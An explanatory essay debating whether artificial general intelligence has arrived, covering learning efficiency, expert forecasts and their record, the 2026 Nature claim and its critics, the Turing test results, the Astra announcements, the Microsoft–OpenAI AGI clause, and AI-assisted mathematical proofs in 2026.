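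Today's AI models still need far more data than people do. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. The philosopher Raphaël Millière gives a small example in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026). A model could draw a pelican riding a bicycle, but when he and his colleagues asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, it kept drawing the pelican on top. A seven-year-old girl drew it correctly at once, although nobody had asked her to before.

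One reply is that evolution prepared the child's brain, so part of a model's training should be compared to evolution rather than to the child's own learning. This argument is limited, because the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information. Another reply is that a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which is how people use it.

But learning in this way does not change a model's parameters. Several researchers therefore think the missing ability is continual learning, which means continuing to learn after training without losing earlier skills. This is difficult because the same parameters store many skills. If engineers train a network only on tax law, the changes that improve its tax advice can make its French worse.

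A model without continual learning should do badly in a job that depends on months of experience. Developers partly work around this with harnesses that store notes and with models that can read very long inputs. An agent can look up a note that a customer prefers short emails, but notes are less useful for skills that people learn through practice, such as judging when a negotiation is about to fail. Millière said in April 2026 that ChatGPT still did not update its core parameters directly from what users told it. In the same article, the computer scientist David Krueger said that current systems cannot stay coherent for as long as people can.

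### What researchers expect

For its March 2025 report, AAAI asked researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports this as 76% of 475 researchers. The number who answered this question may be smaller, since people could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% answered those about robots and other systems with bodies. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which puts roughly 160 people on Marcus's side.

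The answers also depend on what people count as a current approach. AAAI did this work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reinforcement learning for long reasoning was new. Someone who considered it a new approach could have doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough and still expected AGI soon.

Demis Hassabis similarly said at Davos that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI, yet he gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade. By AGI he means a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning, and he thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who appeared with him, expected AI to do the work of all software developers within a year and "Nobel-level"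 research in several fields within two.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts a more exact question. It defined AGI as a system on the market that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

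Leaders of AI companies are much more confident. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising earlier results from the same panel, notes that they expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. They may know of results that outsiders have not seen, but they also have a great deal of money at stake. Barfield (2025) quotes the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting, who said that companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested, less cynically, that people who believe in present methods are more likely to join the companies using them.

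The critics have interests too. LeCun is building a company on the claim that language models are a dead end, and Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize, which rewards progress on his puzzles. Marcus built an AI company, sold it to Uber, and has staked his reputation on the limits of neural networks. Academics have a professional reason to hope for cheaper methods because, according to AAAI, the leading models are too expensive for universities to develop.

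### The record of AGI forecasts

In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985, the most successful AI programs were expert systems, each of which applied hand-written rules in one narrow field.

In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. This did not surprise Armstrong and Sotala, because experts develop good judgement when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts AGI in twenty years gets no feedback until it is too late to learn from it. Some older forecasts cannot be judged yet. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and in 2011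 Shane Legg gave it a 50% chance by 2028.

Surveying many researchers avoids relying on a few enthusiasts, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, with results published in January 2024. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But they gave a 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation only by 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Some near-term estimates were also too late. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2027, but it could do so within a year or two.

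80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed several kinds of expert forecast and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

In October 2026, Todd compared recent forecasts with the results and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated them. His examples include the benchmarks FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare systems.

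| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours long by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
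| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about both benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert predicted only 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd says his own forecasts were wrong because he had assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might slow down again, and because he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points instead of a doubling. By that measure, the same step from 10% leads to 20%, not 12%.

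Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

These results are evidence against the prediction that present methods would stall by 2026, but they are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Todd mostly scored test results and revenue over 18 months, and a model can reach 94% on FrontierMath without being able to learn a new job. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The lack of such effects also makes Amodei's forecast about software developers, which has a deadline of January 2027, look much too early.

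AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks some of the boldest public predictions, is less favorable to the optimists. By September 2026 it had graded five of its eleven forecasts and found four wrong. Hinton had thought radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code by then. Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five cases are too few to support a general conclusion, but the optimists did better at predicting an exam result than changes in the workplace.

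The most aggressive recent forecasts are about automating AI research. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to doing this. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that during 2027 a company would probably rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the group's most optimistic member had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group moved its forecast earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

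Even if today's methods are not enough, AGI could arrive soon if AI systems can search for the missing ideas themselves. They could run far more experiments than human researchers, but they would still have to find ideas that LeCun, Marcus and Chollet have not yet turned into a working general system.

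## The view that general intelligence has already been built

Some researchers have argued since 2023 that AGI is already here. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, went further in their essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They expected people to look back on the models of the time as the first true examples of AGI despite their flaws, much as we now regard ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. GPT-4 was a weak candidate by the later standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, scoring only 27% on their list of human abilities.

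Models had improved a great deal by February 2026. That month, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in the title of their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and his three co-authors work on machine learning, linguistics and philosophy.

### The standard of an individual human

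Chen and his colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can still judge by clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They count a system as generally intelligent if it performs strongly, and not just superficially, in many fields, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.

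They compare the machine with one person, not with humanity as a whole. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university. (LLMs are large language models.) A good lawyer may be hopeless at physics, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. The comment therefore lists four things that a machine does not need:

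- **Perfection.** Even experts have gaps in their own subjects.
- **Universality.** No person can do every cognitive task.
- **Similarity to humans.** The human brain is only one possible design for an intelligent system.
- **Superintelligence.** A machine can be generally intelligent without surpassing people.

Chen and colleagues also don't require a body. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, found this inconsistent, because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it human-centred bias when critics include physical skills. The word "cognitive" may resolve the conflict, if it excludes controlling one's muscles. But planning how to get a sofa down a narrow staircase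 is surely cognitive, and a system that has only handled text and pictures may be bad at it.

As evidence, Chen and colleagues describe three levels of achievement.

| Level | What a system has to show | Their verdict on current language models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Reached |
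| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people make any |

They think the evidence accumulates, though no single result settles the matter. They say we judge other people's intelligence the same way, from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. For example, a doctor whose patient has a fever, a rash and a brother with measles diagnoses measles because it explains all three together better than anything else does.

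Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, accepted this kind of inference in the same Daily Nous discussion but objected that it has to use everything we know. A quick look is enough to recognise an apple in a grocery store, but we would look more closely if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit. We know that engineers trained language models on human writing to give answers people would approve of, so a human-like answer is weaker evidence when it comes from a model. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly calls it circular to build and judge a system by the same tests. These are good reasons to give more weight to tests that developers could not prepare for, but not to ignore performance altogether.

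Maudlin also argued that good answers could come from an enormous table that lists a reply to everything anyone might type, and nobody would call such a table intelligent. But no such table could exist. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10<sup>443</sup> possible opening messages of 300 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replied that the table's size does not matter, because the example only has to show that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. The example does show that, but a table that cannot exist cannot explain how a real model produces its answers. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers and be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

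### What the Turing test measured

The first level of evidence includes an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment). Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested several programs in Turing's imitation game. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the full results, which cover 1,023 games of up to five minutes with students and people recruited online.

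| Program | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person beside it, so it scored above the 50% expected of a program that nobody can distinguish from people. For 15-minute games, Jones and Bergen had to use GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 59%.

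The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, but it could hardly have made the model better at reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or logic in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Benjamin Bergen concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

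A program still needs considerable ability with language to beat a real person in a direct comparison, and ELIZA's result shows that a few tricks are not enough. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence for adequate conversation, the lowest of the three levels, but it provides very little evidence about whether the same program could do a person's job or learn a new subject.

### Three objections and the answers to them

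In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", because they string words together according to probabilities without reference to meaning. Critics of AGI claims often add that such a system only recombines patterns from its training data, so it must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reject this objection. Their expert level includes success on mathematical olympiad problems, which is evidence against the objection because the organisers set new problems every year.

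Gary Marcus and two co-authors replied to the comment in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that models had solved some open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. But they attribute these successes to quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and note that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them. Lack of attention cannot explain why the Navier–Stokes problem stayed open, because it was already famous when OpenAI announced in September that one of its models had produced a proposed proof. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing techniques. If recombining them can solve problems that people had left open, calling a system a recombiner no longer tells us which problems it will fail on. Models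 may still grasp no meaning, but that claim, like Searle's Chinese room argument, puts no limit on what they can solve.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object more broadly that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and then did so with photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In the same way, they argue, language models only approximate intelligence. Chen and colleagues can answer that a machine need not work as a person does. The objection is stronger when the different process leads to different results. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite tests in which medical models kept giving correct answers when key information was missing, but became unstable when the cases changed slightly. A model that names the right disease without seeing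 the scan must have used some other clue, which may be absent at another hospital.

Alfredo Vannacci goes further and rejects the comparison with people altogether. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what language models do because we know that engineers built them to predict tokens. He would accept a claim of AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

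No machine could meet this condition, since some physical mechanism always accounts for what a machine does. People would also fail it if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, yet nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Vannacci's explanation is also very incomplete. GPT-2, from 2019, predicted tokens too but could barely keep a story consistent, so token prediction cannot explain why later models can do so much more. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's co-authors, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

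Another common objection concerns hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact. Chen and colleagues answer that hallucination is becoming less common and that people also confidently assert false memories. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single absurd mistake disproves intelligence, but people can often tell which of their answers are doubtful. One reader of Daily Nous remarked that a philosophy professor can say more or less where her knowledge runs out.

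Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. The first marks 15 answers as uncertain, including nine of her ten mistakes, so her client can check those 15 and be left with one error. The second marks none, so the client would have to check all 100. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report a similar difference in a 2025 study in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. The study's age makes it weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it tests whether confidence drops when evidence is poor, which the comparison with human error leaves out.

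The third objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but if the rules for moving the pieces changed, the fast learner would probably be ahead within weeks. The reply therefore works only if general intelligence means what a system can do now, rather than how well it can learn, which is François Chollet's definition. The lawyer who is hopeless at physics could usually learn some if her work required it, whereas a language model that lacks a skill may not gain it until its developers train a new version.

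Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the term AGI originally required this flexibility in new situations, and that claims of success depend on weakening that requirement. They are right about Goertzel and Wang, who wanted systems that could learn to solve problems in any domain. But they treat definitions based on paid work as a recent change, which is doubtful because Mark Gubrud's test in 1997 was already whether a machine could replace people in industrial and military work.

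### The announcements of September 2026

Seven months after the *Nature* comment, which was about language models in general, two executives made the same claim about a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios (2026) used in its headline. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Android Authority, the company did not officially call the model AGI.

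Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. That is a wide range of tasks for one system, though OpenAI chose what to demonstrate. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

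Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips OpenAI had used to train Astra. Nvidia makes those chips, so he had an obvious interest in the claim. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had also said in March that AGI "has already been achieved". If that was true, AGI cannot have arrived with a model released six months later.

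Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing but also criticised Marcus. It argued that several of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage require something closer to superintelligence, and that independent critics keep changing the standard.

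Other experts were sceptical for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Chen and colleagues could accept this, since they do not require a machine to do everything. A few odd failures would not matter much by their standard, but failures across a whole kind of task, such as learning on the job, would.

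Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney did not think the public evidence could show that Astra was AGI, because no definition is stable enough to test the claim against. Chen and colleagues would reply that we recognise tall people without agreeing on a minimum height. This works for someone two metres tall but not for someone slightly above average, and people disagree about which one Astra resembles. The blog post *Turing cycles* suggests that the comparison may have no single answer, because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities and a system can have it in one sense but not another.

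A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years and found that none is generally accepted. Besides Turing's imitation game, the proposals include some very different tasks:

- The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.
- The Coffee Test, which comes from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee.
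- The Robot Student Test requires a machine to take university courses and earn a degree.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. It noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested Astra on unfamiliar puzzles and saw real progress, but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The public evidence therefore showed that Astra had strong and unusually broad abilities, but not that it met any agreed standard.

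### When the word had legal force

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI could have cost Microsoft money by declaring that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, had a licence to use its technology, but the companies had agreed that Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed.

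| Date | How the agreement dealt with AGI |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner |
| 2023 | AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI |
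| April 2026 | AGI no longer affected the payments or the licence |

The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on economically valuable work, is too vague to determine when a licence ends. The profit test was much easier to apply, but it did not measure intelligence. A company could pass it by earning $100 billion from a narrow system that only placed advertisements, and would fail it after building a machine with every human ability if it gave the machine away.

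The panel would at least have had to consider what the systems could do. If it had found that AGI had been reached, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to post-AGI models through 2032, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The magazine asked how the experts would decide that a machine had reached human-level intelligence, but they never had to make that decision.

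On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with fixed dates. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz (2026) gives the share as 20%. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, no panel had to verify his claim, and it had no effect on either company's payments.

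## Why chess, Go and mathematics did not settle the question

Chen and colleagues count gold medals at mathematics olympiads among their evidence that language models have general intelligence. The inference is natural, because a person who can solve olympiad problems can usually learn to do many other things, and people once reasoned the same way about chess.

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

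### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could not have talked about poetry. It chose its moves by looking ahead and scoring the positions it might reach. Suppose it has found that one move leads to a score of at least 0, whatever the opponent does. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that leads to a score of −5. It can reject the second move without checking other replies, because a good opponent would choose that reply or an even stronger one. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead means examining about 2 trillion positions. Skipping replies this way can reduce that to about 3 million if the program examines the best moves first.

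The scoring function added up about 8,000 features of a position, such as how exposed the king was. IBM's engineers set most of the values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. The engineers also designed chips that let the machine examine up to 200 million positions a second.

Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that he was wrong. Its chips generated chess moves and its evaluation function scored chess positions, so neither would have helped it play draughts, let alone discuss poetry.

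### One learning method for several games

Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go, where a player often has about 250 legal moves and nobody managed to write a good scoring function. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead learned a scoring function, a neural network that estimated the chance of winning. A second network suggested promising moves. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from human games and then had it play against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

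AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. It started with the rules and a network whose parameters were random, and repeated three steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it explores the continuations that the network rates most highly.
2. Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves this search preferred and predicts who actually won.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

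After 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its search was closer to what Dreyfus had called zeroing in.

The same method also produced superhuman players of Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The method was fairly general, but each player was narrow because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not play Go, because its inputs described a chessboard. A person who knew chess would have a head start at shogi, but AlphaZero's experience of chess did not give it one.

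Even within one game, a program with superhuman strength can still lack some abilities of a strong human player. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned in a similar way. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones while making moves elsewhere to draw its responses. A good human player would have noticed the plan. Other researchers had found the weakness by training a program to look for one.

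### Mathematics in 2026

Language models took on a much wider range of problems. OpenAI announced its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and released results on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts that these included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Williams (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 20 November.

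On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

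*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Software can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in a file, but someone also has to check that the statement is the right one, so volunteers used two independent tools to compare it with the version that experts had vetted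 for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the result concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each quantity is a sum of about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another does not change it. The same operation can change the permanent, and the best known methods for calculating it need roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n rows.

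The new proofs show that no fixed power of n is enough steps to compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that at least e<sup>c(ln n)<sup>4/3</sup></sup> steps are needed, for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power n<sup>k</sup>, which equals e<sup>k ln n</sup>, because c(ln n)<sup>4/3</sup> eventually exceeds k ln n however large k is.

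An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, according to 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The article quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge University as saying the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

Publicly available models can do research too. In the same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

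### What a hard theorem shows about generality

These results are better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory. Ernst and Newell had to prepare a new representation for each kind of task they gave the General Problem Solver, but a language model can read a problem as mathematicians state it and choose its own approach. The same kind of model also writes software, drafts letters and holds conversations. However, the evidence of breadth comes mainly from these other tasks, because proving a harder theorem shows only that a system is better at mathematics.

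Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Gary Marcus made a similar point in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to Deep Blue's special-purpose use of brute force, and argues that AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. This is a reasonable objection to treating the Riemann proof as the work of a machine alone, but it applies less well to the following week's results, for which AI systems apparently needed much less help.

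Marcus also complains that the proof is 250,000 pages long and has not yet taught anyone how to do mathematics. The page count comes from Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). But Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

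Marcus's best argument is that mathematics suits machines unusually well. Lean can check proofs automatically, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge scale. The model can also draw on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines that people contributed over several years. Biology and business have nothing comparable, and much of the work in those fields is too open-ended for software to check.

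Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, draws a similar line. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He thinks that includes AI research itself, while Marcus expects little effect on most work. The proof also doesn't show whether learning to reason about checkable problems makes a model better at other kinds, so researchers have to test it on those.

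The number of problems the models tried is another reason for caution. Mowshowitz reported in October, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It made progress on 372 of them, about 9%, so someone who saw only the successes would overestimate its chances on the next one. Yudkowsky replies that the Riemann hypothesis was different, because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He notes that a week before the announcement, forecasters still did not expect a proof until 2035.

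### The Fields medallists' declaration

Some leading mathematicians object to using famous problems as a benchmark at all. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration on 11 September by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies may harm mathematics by producing answers faster than people can learn from them.

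The declaration is about the future of mathematics and takes no position on AGI, but it helps explain how a test can stop working. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas, which other mathematicians could study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. A machine may produce a correct proof without giving people the understanding that came from such ideas. Moshkovitz said the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". But when she asked Astra to state two of the proof's main claims, it pieced them together from different parts of the paper, so models may also help people understand such proofs.

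Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains replies from two mathematicians. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that if celebrated problems turn out to be fairly easy for machines, this is a discovery about how much human ingenuity they required. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, and so have also used results as a proxy for understanding.

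### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

People often stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Reading printed text, for example, was once a central problem in AI and is now an ordinary scanner feature.

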